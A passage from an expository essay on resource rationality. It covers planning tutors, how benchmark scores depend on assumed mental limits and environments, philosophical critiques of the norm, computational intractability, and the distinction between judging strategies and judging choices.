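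The tutor taught some parts of the strategy much better than others. On the test problems, 73% of first requests in the tutored group went to one of the two most reliable experts, compared with 43% in the group without a tutor. The share of first requests about the most important criterion was 64% with a tutor and 43% without. Both groups moved on to another project after a rating below 5 in 65% of the relevant cases, so the tutor made no difference there. After a rating of 5, only 11% of the tutored group's next requests were for the second opinion the strategy calls for, compared with 7% without a tutor. Perhaps participants thought a top rating from a reliable expert didn't need checking.

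## What the score assumes about the planner and the environment

For every benchmark, a researcher has to specify not only λ but also which strategies the planner could have used and the environment in which their returns are averaged. Changing either of these two assumptions can change a person's score even if she plans exactly as before. A tutor relies on the same assumptions, since it helps only if the learner can carry out the strategy it teaches and the strategy suits the decisions she will face.

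### Adding and removing operations

In the two-route example, a look reveals a route's exact worth and takes 1 point off the score, and the best strategy scores 2.875. Suppose the traveller could also glance at a route, which takes off only 0.25 points but reveals only whether the route is worth more or less than zero, just as a hotel's star rating takes less time to read than its reviews. One glance has the same expected return as one look, 3.75, because she would use a single look only to tell whether the route is worth more or less than zero. The glance scores 3.5, and no combination of glances and looks scores higher. The old best strategy now gets 82% of the best possible score instead of 100%.

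Removing an operation has the opposite effect. Suppose there are two routes with two stops each. Each first stop is worth −1 or +1, and each second stop is worth −10 or +10. If each look subtracts 1 point from the score, the best strategy is to look at one of the second stops, which scores 4 points. A planner who can't look at a second stop until she has looked at the first needs two looks and scores at most 3. Her two looks are fully resource-rational if she can't start at the end, but reach only 75% of the best score if she can.

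People usually plan forwards, but after training with feedback they nearly always looked at the end of a route first, so this strategy was available to them. The maze with one good branch is harder to interpret. A minority of participants in He and Lieder's experiment discovered its best strategy, which shows that people can carry it out. The others may have made good use of the strategies they knew, and their low scores partly reflect a failure to discover a new one.

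A memory limit can change which strategy is best. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a memory strategy designed for seven items might be disastrous for a person who can hold only four. Suppose someone hears the prices of seven hotels and then phones them to find the cheapest room, and each hotel is full half the time. If she can hold seven prices in memory, she should remember them all. But if she can hold only four, tries to remember all seven and forgets three at random, she will have forgotten the cheapest hotel with a free room 43% of the time. She would do better to remember only the four cheapest, because that fails only when all four are full, which happens one time in 16.

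Researchers also have to decide how accurate each operation is. In the flight-planning model of Heindrich and colleagues, one number sets the accuracy of every planning operation. That is reasonable in their experiment, where a computer supplies the estimates, but people who have to judge airports for themselves may differ in accuracy. In the earlier example of an unchecked airport, an estimate that is typically off by 14 points adds 2.7 points to the expected return, while one that is typically off by 28 points adds only 1.2. If the score deducts 2 points for making an estimate, only the more accurate planner should make one.

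The benchmarks for planning experiments mostly leave out people's limits. They are the best strategies among all possible rules for choosing clicks, including rules that nobody could follow without a computer. On the maps where every location had the same range of rewards, people averaged 6.54 points, or 70% of the optimal score. The flowchart that Skirzyński and colleagues derived for such maps scores 7.03. If people could follow only rules as simple as that one, their average would be 93% of the best score they could achieve. This restriction is probably too strict for at least some people, but nobody knows where the right benchmark lies between the two.

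### What may count as a limit

Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article worry about the freedom to choose these limits. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, object that the framework doesn't restrict what a researcher may call a limit. The limit may be time in studies of decision-making, storage in studies of memory, and the effort of communicating in studies of language. If researchers can pick a new limit for every topic, they can explain almost any result after the fact, and their explanations will have little in common.

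People often misjudge how likely it is that two things will both occur, and *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes three explanations. People may average the two probabilities instead of combining them correctly, which is more accurate when their estimates are noisy. They may represent probabilities in a simplified form that saves mental resources. Or they may imagine only a few cases, because imagining more takes time. Each explanation makes the errors look like a sensible response to a different limit, and the three are probably incompatible. Showing that a behaviour would be optimal under some limit is therefore weak evidence that people have that limit.

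In *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans* (2020), the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argues that in most experimental tasks, a researcher can find assumptions that make behaviour look close to rational. He concludes that claims about how rational people are require models with nothing left to adjust. In the extreme case, if a model included only the strategy each person actually used, everyone would get a perfect score. Fitting λ to a person's behaviour creates the same problem.

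Bates and colleagues propose using the same limit everywhere, which is how much information a person can transmit or store. They treat visual memory as a channel through which someone sends a message to her future self. With a high-capacity channel, she can later recall fine details of a picture, but with a low-capacity one she may recall only that it showed a boy eating an apple. Using a single limit would leave much less room for convenient assumptions, but it could not replace a count of planning operations, as the example of the remote digit of π shows.

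Lieder and Griffiths had addressed the problem in the article. They write that people's strategies have to be optimal for their actual limits, and that researchers should ideally measure those limits separately, for example with tests of processing speed or memory. In their view, the resulting strategy can serve as a norm only when these conditions are met. They acknowledge that the limits are still hard to measure. Without such measurements, they would judge a model by how well it predicts results it was not designed to explain.

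Independent measurement would stop researchers from choosing a limit because it makes people look rational, but it answers only part of the objection. A memory test measures how many items someone can hold, not whether she can start planning a route from its end, so researchers can't use it to list the strategies available to her. The result may also depend on the task. Lieder and Griffiths cite research suggesting that people adjust how much memory they use according to the costs and benefits. If so, part of the apparently fixed limit is a choice and should be counted in the cost of planning.

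Mental processes also compete with each other. Doing mental arithmetic while remembering a three-digit number is hard, although each task is easy alone (Haas and Klein, 2020, *Holistic resource-rational analysis*). A memory test taken in isolation may therefore overestimate how much a person can remember while adding up the rewards on six routes.

Practice can also raise a limit. *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations* (Davis and Marcus, 2020) mentions the method of loci, a memory technique in which a person imagines each item at a different place along a familiar walk. The set of strategies that a person's brain can carry out, if taken literally, includes those that would take her a month to learn. A researcher who wants to know how well she is planning tonight would leave those out and give her a higher grade.

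### Averaging over possible environments

Lieder and Griffiths's more general formula for a resource-rational decision replaces the true environment with the information available about it:

h\* = argmax<sub>h ∈ H(B)</sub> 𝔼<sub>E | i</sub> [ 𝔼[ u(result) ] − 𝔼[ cost ] ]

Here i is the information a person has from their own experience, from other people and from evolution. The outer average covers every environment E compatible with i, weighted by its probability. The best strategy has the highest average score across all these environments, even if a different strategy would be better in each one.

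Suppose the traveller doesn't know whether the two routes are worth −10, −5, +5 or +10, as before, or only a tenth as much, and she considers the two cases equally likely. A look takes 1 point off her score and shows her a route's value and which case she is in. If she looks once and takes a second look only after +5 or −5, she averages 2.875 points when the stakes are high and −0.625 when they are low. Her overall average is 1.125 points, so she should look.

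Suppose she is in an experiment where the stakes are always low. The best strategy there is never to look, so she scores 0.625 points below the benchmark and appears to plan too much. By the general formula her planning is resource-rational, at least until she has seen enough trips to realise that the stakes never change. Lieder and Griffiths cite several studies that give similar explanations for apparent biases, including the gambler's fallacy (the belief that tails is due after a run of heads). People's preference for planning forwards may be another example. In such cases, Lieder and Griffiths suggest presenting the problem in a form that fits the assumptions behind people's usual strategies.

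This kind of explanation is easy to abuse because almost any strategy is best in some environment. Taking a route without looking, for example, is best wherever the stakes are low enough. Researchers therefore need evidence about the environments people live in. Rahnev argues that they can never have all of it, since the formula covers everything a person has experienced and everything that shaped her ancestors' brains. He is right about the complete formula, so nobody can use it to prove that a behaviour is strictly rational. But researchers can still use the formula to work out which strategy is best given a limited body of information, such as the instructions for an experiment.

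### Strategies for a mistaken description

Several of the researchers who built the planning tutors have applied the general formula to tasks that people describe incorrectly. Their method treats the description as evidence about the real environment, whereas algorithms normally look for a good strategy for the task as described. It uses a model of people's typical errors to calculate how likely each possible environment is, given the description, and then searches for the strategy with the highest average score across those environments.

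They first tested the method on maps with three steps and three locations at each step. One location at each step held a gain or loss of 24 or 48 points, another held 4 or 8, and the third held 1 or 2. Each look subtracted 1 point. The three kinds of location could be in any order, but the first two steps always shared the same order, so there were 36 possible environments. To imitate faulty memory, the researchers wrote descriptions that gave all three steps the same order. Half of the time they used the order from the last step, as if someone remembered only the most recent one. Otherwise they used the order from the first two steps, as if the person had overlooked the exception. Each description was compatible with 11 environments and was completely correct only one time in six.

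The table shows the average RR-scores of the strategies that three discovery methods found. BMPS mixes short-sighted and long-sighted estimates, and the other two train neural networks.

| Discovery method | Trusting the description | Allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|
| BMPS | 42.47 | 53.25 |
| Deep meta-reinforcement learning | 35.54 | 49.16 |
| Deep recurrent Q-network | 35.75 | 46.26 |

The Q-network that treated the description as accurate always looked at the same three locations, whatever it found there. When BMPS allowed for errors in the description, its strategy was to keep looking until it found the large gain or loss at each step.

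The researchers then recruited 357 people and taught some of them these strategies through ten demonstrations. Both tutors relied only on the description, but the test took place in the true environment.

| Training | Average RR-score |
|---|---|
| Tutor that allowed for errors | 41.6 |
| Practice on maps that matched the description | 36.2 |
| No training | 33.5 |
| Tutor that trusted the description | 33.1 |

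Learning a good strategy for the wrong map was therefore no better than learning nothing. However, the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of allowing for errors, because the two tutors also used different discovery methods, BMPS and the Q-network. Their strategies differed by 17.5 points in the simulations, and about 7 of those points came from using BMPS. The better tutor also had a perfect model of the errors, because the researchers had used the same model to write the descriptions.

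A second experiment used real people's errors. After exclusions, 43 people watched the returns of two imaginary stocks over 50 rounds and estimated how often each range of returns occurred. The algorithms used these estimates to find strategies for choosing between gambles with hidden payoffs, and a separate group's estimates provided the model of people's errors. The researchers then recruited 516 people for the test. Those whose tutor allowed for errors averaged 16.25 points, compared with 14.26 for those whose tutor did not and 13.60 for those without a tutor. The first group's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant, but the researchers counted each person's ten choices as separate observations, so the evidence may be weaker than the tests suggest.

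People who had no useful lesson still did substantially better in this task than the strategies from the methods that trusted the estimates. A benchmark based on a mistaken description can therefore be lower than what ordinary people achieve, and matching it would not indicate good planning.

A strategy with a good average can still do badly in some environments. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more cautious rule, *maximin*, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad. Under maximin, the traveller should never look when she doesn't know the stakes, because looking loses 0.625 points on average if the stakes are low. But she then gives up 2.875 points whenever they are high.

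### Possibilities that nobody has listed

The general formula still requires a list of possible environments and a probability for each. In *What are the appropriate axioms of rationality for reasoning under uncertainty*, Atmanspacher, Basieva and colleagues (2020) doubt that people can specify such probabilities when they decide whom to marry, which job to accept or what house to buy. A person considering houses for around $250,000 may not know how much weight to give a difference of $800, but she knows that $900,000 is beyond her budget. Atmanspacher and colleagues argue that a definition of rationality should start from how people deal with vague information like this.

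Vague information is often enough, though. The traveller who was unsure about the stakes assumed that high and low stakes were equally likely, but looking is best whenever the chance of high stakes is above 18%. If she thinks high stakes are "quite likely", she doesn't need a more exact figure. She needs one only when the probabilities she considers reasonable lie on both sides of 18%.

Leaving a possibility off the list is more dangerous. Suppose a bank is working out what to check before it grants a mortgage, and house prices hold steady in every scenario it considers. In each scenario the bank could recover its money by selling the house, so the calculation gives no value to checking the borrower's savings. Adding more scenarios with steady prices would not change this. If prices then collapse, the strategy of skipping that check may fail badly, even though it had the highest average score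 across the listed scenarios.

Lieder and Griffiths acknowledged in 2020 that researchers had applied their methods only to laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure. They see the general formula as a way to make strategies robust to errors in a model of the real world. The formula helps if the model includes the true environment but assigns it the wrong probability, though not if the model assigns it zero probability.

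### The case for simple rules

Supporters of *ecological rationality*, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, study which rules of thumb work well in which natural environments. These rules ignore most of the available information. This saves effort, and it can also lead to better decisions because a person with little experience may badly misjudge how much the information is worth.

Suppose ten towns differ in how enjoyable they are, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A traveller can read one rating of each town, and a rating is typically off by 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be 7.8 points above the mean. If she takes the ratings at face value, she will think comparing them is worth 5 points of effort. But the town with the highest rating is on average only 0.3 points better than the mean, so she would do better to go to the nearest town without reading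 any ratings.

With an accurate model of the ratings, the same simple rule has the higher RR-score, because comparing the ratings gains 0.3 points and the score deducts 5 for the computation. Lieder and Griffiths expect their approach to favour simple rules in nearly all cases, because it deducts the mental effort of anything more complicated. In the gambling experiment, for example, when one outcome was much more likely than the others, BMPS with an allowance for errors found a strategy that amounts to finding out which outcome is most likely, then looking for a gamble that pays well if it happens.

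The two approaches therefore often recommend similar behaviour and differ mainly in how they find it. Calculating the best rule requires a model of the environment, and a wrong model can give a bad rule a high score. Collecting rules that work avoids the calculation, but researchers still have to find out where each rule works. Lieder and Griffiths also complain that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

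Even without a model of the environment, researchers can compare strategies by trying them out. They can assign a different group of people to each strategy, record how the decisions turn out and how long they take, and subtract the cost of the time from the value of the outcomes. Lieder and Griffiths regard such real-world performance as the ultimate test of a discovered strategy. Researchers can learn from such a trial which strategy scores higher, but they need a model to calculate how much better the best possible strategy would have done.

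## Whether a high score means a rational decision

When researchers report that people reached 70% of the optimal score, they may mean only that people could have earned more points. Saying that people decided less rationally than they should have is a further claim. Lieder and Griffiths seem undecided about whether to judge people by resource rationality. In their 2020 article, they deny having designed it as a new standard for judging people, but they end by hoping that it will give psychologists a normative standard with which to compare human performance. They also propose to redefine a cognitive bias as a violation of resource rationality instead of a violation of logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. In a summary of his dissertation, Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality itself as making the best possible use of limited mental resources when thinking and deciding.

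### Three uses of one benchmark

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study of bounded rationality includes descriptive accounts of how people think, normative accounts of how they ought to think and prescriptive accounts of how to help them think better. Researchers use resource rationality for all three, and the difference becomes clear when people's strategies differ from the benchmark. In the flight-planning task, for example, people without a tutor usually began with a near airport, while the benchmark strategy is to plan backwards from the destinations.

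A psychologist modelling the mind treats this disagreement as a possible fault in her model. Following Lieder and Griffiths's procedure, she revises her assumptions about the task or about people's mental operations, perhaps by adding a cost for thinking far ahead, and derives a new optimal strategy. She doesn't have to believe that people are rational. In their reply to commentators, Lieder and Griffiths call that assumption a tool for searching through the endless possible mechanisms, and accept that its successes can show only that it is useful. Rahnev compares this to studying a person who jogs a kilometre. The jogger probably doesn't run at the best possible pace, but knowing how quickly her muscles tire helps us understand her running.

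An engineer building a tutor sees the same disagreement as an opportunity. She teaches people to start with the far airports and checks whether their scores rise. If the scores rise, the tutor is useful whether or not anyone was irrational before. Most earlier attempts to improve decisions taught people the rules of logic and probability, whereas Lieder and Griffiths would teach simple rules that suit a limited mind.

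Only someone who uses the benchmark as a norm would conclude that the participants made a mistake. In *Resource Rationality*, the philosopher Thomas Icard describes the theory as both a framework for normative assessment and a source of scientific hypotheses. A researcher can use it for both, but not with the same data. If she estimates the costs of thinking from people's clicks and then uses those costs to score the same clicks, a high score is very weak evidence that people decided rationally.

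### Where the norm gets its authority

Philosophers disagree about whether, and how much, people's limits should affect theories of rationality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that they should. Nobody is required to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train. Likewise, he thinks, nobody is required to do reasoning that is impossible for them, and it may be irrational to do reasoning that takes too much time and effort.

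Thorstad distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this view. On the weak version, ideal and bounded rationality are compatible ways of judging the same person. Someone who declines to calculate Savage's remote digit of π falls short of the ideal but may be perfectly rational for a human being. On the strong version, which Thorstad prefers, there is only one kind of rationality and it depends on our limits, so the same person doesn't fall short of anything. A researcher can use the RR-score with either version, but it could replace the classical standard only on the strong one.

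Even if limits matter, subtracting the cost of thinking from the return may not be the right way to include them. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* on the Brains Blog, Thorstad says that a theory of bounded rationality should, at a minimum, tell people how to trade off thinking against other activities and recommend quicker thought about less important matters. The RR-score meets both requirements, but so would a formula that subtracted twice the cost of thinking.

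In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, the philosopher Matteo Colombo (2020) asks what gives the standard its authority. He lists the usual arguments for maximising expected utility and doubts that they carry over to resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the authority comes from expected utility theory, because a resource-rational mind gets the most long-run utility that its limits allow. Some of the arguments Colombo lists carry over better than others.

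The long-run argument works well for decisions people make repeatedly. In the two-route example with λ = 1, the adaptive strategy does worse on most single trips than taking route A without looking, but a traveller who uses it for 30 trips has about a 99% chance of being ahead in total. The argument gives much less support for judging a choice by its expected score when people make that choice only once or twice in a lifetime, such as whom to marry.

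The *Dutch book* argument, on the other hand, counts against some resource-rational planners, because it applies to anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a driver hastily puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of a dry day at 50%. She will stake 0.60 points on a bet that returns 1 point if it rains, and 0.50 points on a bet that returns 1 point if it doesn't. Taking both loses her 0.10 points whatever the weather. Her beliefs are irrational by the classical standard, but if checking them would take half a point of effort and people rarely offer her such bets, she gets a higher RR-score by leaving them as they are. Icard (2016), in *Models of Bounded Rationality*, notes that practical shortcuts often diverge radically from what the dominant normative theories prescribe. A defender of resource rationality therefore can't use every argument for those theories.

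Evolution is not a good substitute for these arguments. Kalbach (2020), in *Heuristics and the naturalistic fallacy*, objects that we can't infer how people ought to think from the capacities that evolution gave them. Lieder and Griffiths answer that they keep the two questions apart, and that they attribute functions to the mind only to help them build models. This is a reasonable defence of the modelling method, but it doesn't justify the norm, because a function that researchers assume for convenience gives nobody a reason to think in a particular way. A person's own goals are a better basis for the norm. A traveller who wants a quiet holiday has a reason to plan for one, even if another kind of trip would do more for her reproductive success.

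Colombo also asks how far someone may depart from the best strategy before she counts as irrational. A traveller who always takes one look scores 2.75 points instead of 2.875, and it would be strange to call her irrational for that. Lieder and Griffiths suggest extending the theory to cover how people choose strategies and the limits on that choice. Until someone does this, researchers can measure a person's shortfall, but any line they draw between rational and irrational planning is arbitrary.

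### Who pays for finding the strategy

Suppose that working out why the adaptive strategy beats a single look takes enough thought to lower the traveller's score by 1 point. She would have to use the strategy on eight trips to earn that point back, so for one trip she should settle for a single look. But to find this out, she has to compare the strategy's gain with the point she would lose by working it out, which takes more thought. She could then ask whether that comparison was worthwhile, and so on without end.

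An endless series of questions can take a finite amount of thought. If the first took 1 point's worth and each later one took a tenth as much as the one before, the total would be about 1.11 points. But thinking about what to think about may well take more effort than the thinking itself. In the flight-planning study, the largest tree search took 14 seconds to choose each look. If every level took 14 times as long as the one below it, the total would grow without limit.

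Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution and learning have usually supplied a strategy already. This justifies leaving the search for a strategy out of the score for a single plan. Using a good habit gets the same score whether a person inherited it or spent a year developing it.

That is less satisfactory when people have to learn during the experiment. Suppose one learner scores nothing on her first 100 trips because she is trying out strategies, then finds the best one and scores 20 points on each of the last 20, for a total of 400. Another learner settles at once for a rule that earns 15 points per trip and collects 1,800. The first scores more per trip by the end, but the second made better use of the 120 trips. A total over all the trips includes the points lost while finding the strategy, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which level of thinking that loss belongs to. For the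 same reason, the original definition, which covers a whole life, doesn't require a separate deduction for thinking about thinking.

The reply also depends on the claim that evolution and learning have already solved the problem. In *Multiple conceptions of resource rationality* (2020), the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford object that Lieder and Griffiths assume this without explaining how it happened. They point out that a learner can recognise the best strategy only if she knows how often different situations occur, and she cannot learn this for certain from any finite amount of experience.

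In the two-route example, the adaptive strategy beats a single look by only 0.125 points per trip, and the difference varies a lot from trip to trip. Even if the traveller could see afterwards how the other strategy would have done, she would need about 600 trips before the average difference was twice its standard error. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation may not find the best strategy when many others perform almost as well, and that people may need rules of thumb for choosing their rules of thumb. Using one of those other strategies would lower the score very little. Larger failures are harder to reconcile with the reply. In He and Lieder's maze, 71% of people weren't using the best strategy on their 120th route.

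### When the best strategy is too hard to compute

Lieder and Griffiths, citing the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, note that exact solutions to the problems people supposedly solve are often *intractable*, meaning they would take impossibly long to compute for large problems. Van Rooij and colleagues have also argued that computing the best strategy may be harder than solving the original problem.

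For example, suppose that exactly one of 100 equally likely towns is holding a festival worth 10 points. A driver has time to read ten of a library's 40 guidebooks, each of which covers some of the towns. Choosing a town afterwards is easy. She goes to the festival if she has found it, and otherwise guesses among the towns she hasn't read about. If her ten books cover *c* different towns, and *c* is less than 100, her expected return is 10 × (*c* + 1)/100 points. The best strategy is therefore to read the ten books that together cover the most towns, but there are about 848 million ways to choose ten books from 40.

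Computer scientists call this problem *maximum coverage* and have proved that it is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Maximum coverage has no fast method if at least one problem in NP has none. This assumption, written P ≠ NP, has been neither proved nor disproved.

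The driver can still do fairly well with a simple rule, which is to keep picking whichever book covers the most new towns, much as the myopic rule picks the most useful next look. Her ten books will always cover at least 63% as many towns as the best ten. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a higher percentage on every problem of this kind.

A stronger claim is that the computing time must grow exponentially, doubling each time a fixed number of books is added. Claims like this usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation doesn't make NP-hard problems easy. A method that takes 2<sup>√n</sup> steps is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, and would need only 1,024 steps for a problem of size 100 but about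 10<sup>30</sup> for one of size 10,000.

Some claims of intractability don't depend on these assumptions. The figure of 244 million belief states for a twelve-location map comes from simple counting, though it is an obstacle only for methods that visit every state. Rahnev writes that computing the truly rational strategy will always remain intractable because we lack information about people's past environments, a reason unrelated to P versus NP. Lieder and Griffiths say that choosing perfectly how to decide is even more intractable than deciding perfectly, but they don't offer a proof.

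Resource rationality could still be the right norm even if finding the best strategy is intractable. A best set of ten guidebooks exists even if nobody can identify it, just as a best move exists in a chess position. But intractability makes it less likely that people have the best strategies, because evolution and learning also have to search for them.

It also raises the question of what we can reasonably expect of a person. Thorstad holds that we can't require people to carry out reasoning beyond their abilities. The driver can read the best ten books as easily as any other ten, so in one sense the best strategy is within her abilities, but she can't work out which books they are. Similarly, before a tutor taught them to plan flights, the learners could carry out a better strategy but didn't know what it was.

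Whether that ignorance excuses a low score depends on which limits we make allowances for. Thorstad discusses the philosopher Jennifer Carr's objection that there is no principled way to decide this. Most people would make allowances for slow thinking or a limited memory, but not for overestimating one's own driving ability. Thorstad proposes to make allowances only for a person's *cognitive architecture*, the features of her mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. Her working memory capacity is one of these, but her choice of strategy is not.

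By this test, people who start with the nearest airports have no excuse. But Thorstad makes allowances for architecture partly because nobody can change it at the moment of choice, and a person may be equally unable to invent an unfamiliar strategy then. A low score on a new task is therefore weaker evidence that someone was irrational at the time than that she could learn to plan better.

### Good strategies and foolish choices

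Suppose a commuter always takes the same road to work. Roadworks close it on one morning in a hundred, and she then loses 20 points. She could avoid this by pausing every morning to recall whether she has heard about a closure, but that takes effort worth half a point. Pausing would save her 0.2 points a morning on average, so she scores 0.3 points more by never doing it. One evening she hears on the radio that the road will be closed the next day. In the morning she doesn't pause to recall this, so she takes the road as usual and loses 20 points.

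She knew about the closure, and half a point of thought would have saved her 20 points, yet she was using the better strategy. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality and discusses three ways of dealing with it:

- Philosophers can weaken the norm for choices. If the commuter only has to use the knowledge that comes to mind, her choice was rational after all.
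- They can let a choice inherit its status from the thinking behind it. Simon wrote in 1976 that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, too, she chose rationally.
- They can judge the strategy and the choice separately. She then had a rational strategy and made an irrational choice. Thorstad defends this view, which he calls *level separation*.

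Level separation suits the RR-score best. The score is an average over all the mornings on which the commuter uses her strategy, so it doesn't measure whether she chose well on a particular morning. To judge that choice, we have to consider what she knew when she made it. Judging the strategy and the choice separately also makes sense of luck. Someone who picks one of four roads by throwing a dart at a map will pick the best one a quarter of the time, so she can make the right choice without a good way of choosing.

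The word "resource-rational" should therefore describe strategies, while whether a choice is rational depends on what the person knew. On 98.6% of the maps in Callaway and colleagues' experiment, which charged a fee for each click, people took the best route given the rewards they had revealed, so almost all of their final choices were rational in the classical sense. They earned only 70% of the optimal score because of how they chose which rewards to reveal and when to stop.

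Lieder and Griffiths rely on a similar distinction in their reply to Davis and Marcus, who cite drunk drivers and the hundreds of people who have died taking selfies as evidence that people don't weigh effort against consequences optimally. Lieder and Griffiths respond that even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes think too long, because her resources for deciding how much to think are also limited. Individual mistakes can neither refute nor support a claim about averages, so someone who defends drunk driving as the occasional result of a good strategy would have to show that the strategy does well enough on other occasions to make up for the deaths.

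A person who uses a good strategy for no good reason may not be deciding rationally. In the Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, Thorstad argues that a person inquires rightly if she does what promotes the most value, given her evidence, but rationally only if she also does it for the reasons that make it right. In He and Lieder's maze, a participant could have found the best clicks by chance and repeated them out of habit. Her RR-score would be as high as that of someone who understood why those clicks worked, but by Thorstad's standard only the second person planned rationally.

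### Goals and beliefs

The RR-score measures how well people pursue a goal, whatever the goal is. A burglar who plans a break-in quickly and well can get a high score. In most planning experiments the goal is clear because participants earn money for points, but elsewhere an observer can easily misjudge what someone wants. *Another claim for cognitive history* (Cowles and Kreiner, 2020) gives the example of wealthy Christians in the early Middle Ages who founded monasteries and paid to keep shrines lit day and night. Some of their heirs thought this was a waste of money, but the donors expected a return in the afterlife and also gained political influence.

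Even someone who knows what she wants may find it hard to put a number on it. People need food, rest, company and much else. In *Representing utility and deploying the body*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2020) mentions a list of almost 50 basic human rewards and points out that converting them all into a single measure is likely to be difficult and use up mental resources. Experimenters spare their participants this work by displaying every reward in points.

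People can also value thinking itself. Suppose the traveller with two routes values finding out what each is worth at 1.5 points per route. With λ = 1, always looking at both routes now brings her 5.375 points, compared with 5.125 for the adaptive strategy. A researcher who leaves out her curiosity will conclude that she plans too much. But if researchers are free to assume curiosity, they can make any number of useless looks seem rational. Lewis and Howes (2020), in *Cognitively bounded rational analyses and the crucial role of theories of subjective utility*, therefore call for a theory that restricts what modellers may assume about people's motives, including those that drive exploration and learning.

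The accuracy of a person's beliefs counts toward her score only if it affects her return. Lieder and Griffiths accept that someone can be approximately resource-rational and have mistaken beliefs about astronomy, as long as those beliefs have little effect on the decisions that matter to her. Kalbach finds this absurd because it would make Timon, the cartoon meerkat who thinks that stars are fireflies stuck in the sky, more rational than Galileo, who devoted so much thought to understanding them. Lieder and Griffiths answer that who is more rational depends on what Timon and Galileo each value. For someone who cares above all about advancing knowledge, thousands of hours of astrophysics can be completely resource-rational.

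This resolves Galileo's case, but Timon still has a high score and a silly belief. Level separation gives a more natural answer. Timon may be right not to spend time on astronomy, but his belief about the stars is still unjustified. Thorstad's theory of inquiry allows this answer because he judges the process of inquiry by its consequences without judging the resulting beliefs that way.

Some errors in belief are also hard to explain as a way of saving effort. *Can resources save rationality?* (Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God. They read a fake news report that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted to fraud. Those who accepted the report as true then believed more strongly in Jesus's divinity. A shortage of time or memory might explain why someone underreacts to new evidence,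 but not why the evidence strengthens the belief it contradicts.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that other researchers have already published rational explanations of such effects. Mandelbaum and colleagues had anticipated this reply, and object that those explanations depend on people distrusting the source, whereas these believers had accepted the report. Whoever is right, a researcher who measured only RR-scores would notice the problem only if the stronger belief led to worse decisions.

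### More than one kind of resource rationality

Ma and Woodford show that researchers use "resource rationality" to mean several different things, and the meaning they choose can change who counts as rational.

Some models measure performance by success in a particular task, as the RR-score does, while others measure how much information a person's responses carry about what she perceives, regardless of how she will use it. One of the two routes can be worth any of four equally likely amounts, so a full look at it provides two bits of information. A glance that reveals only whether the route is worth more or less than zero provides one bit. The traveller's expected return is 3.75 points either way, so the look and the glance perform equally well by the first measure, but the look is twice as good by the second. Ma and Woodford think that the information measure may suit the early stages of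 perception, where the brain can't yet know what it will need, but they note that it is suboptimal for almost any particular task.

Models also differ in whether they set a fixed limit on resources or subtract from the return each time a resource is used. If the traveller has two free looks and can't have more, always using both returns 4.375 points, the same as the adaptive strategy. If she loses a point for each look, the adaptive strategy is better by half a point. Models also differ in the period over which they assume people have adapted. Someone may adjust her attention within seconds when the stakes change, while other features of her mind may suit conditions that have lasted for thousands of years.

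Ma and Woodford also find the word "rational" ambiguous. It can mean that someone reached a decision by conscious, logical reasoning, or only that her way of deciding solves a problem efficiently, however it came about. Lieder and Griffiths evidently mean the second, since they expect efficient ways of deciding to come mostly from evolution and learning. In that sense, the cells of the eye can also be resource-rational if they transmit the important information using little energy.

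Lieder and Griffiths agree that anyone who assesses people's rationality should state exactly which kind they are assessing and on what assumptions. They consider this ethically important if someone uses resource rationality to rate individuals, as IQ tests do. They think such an assessment should account for each person's goals, preferences, mental limits and environment. The planning experiments fall well short of this, because they mostly give everyone the same goal and compare them with the same benchmark.
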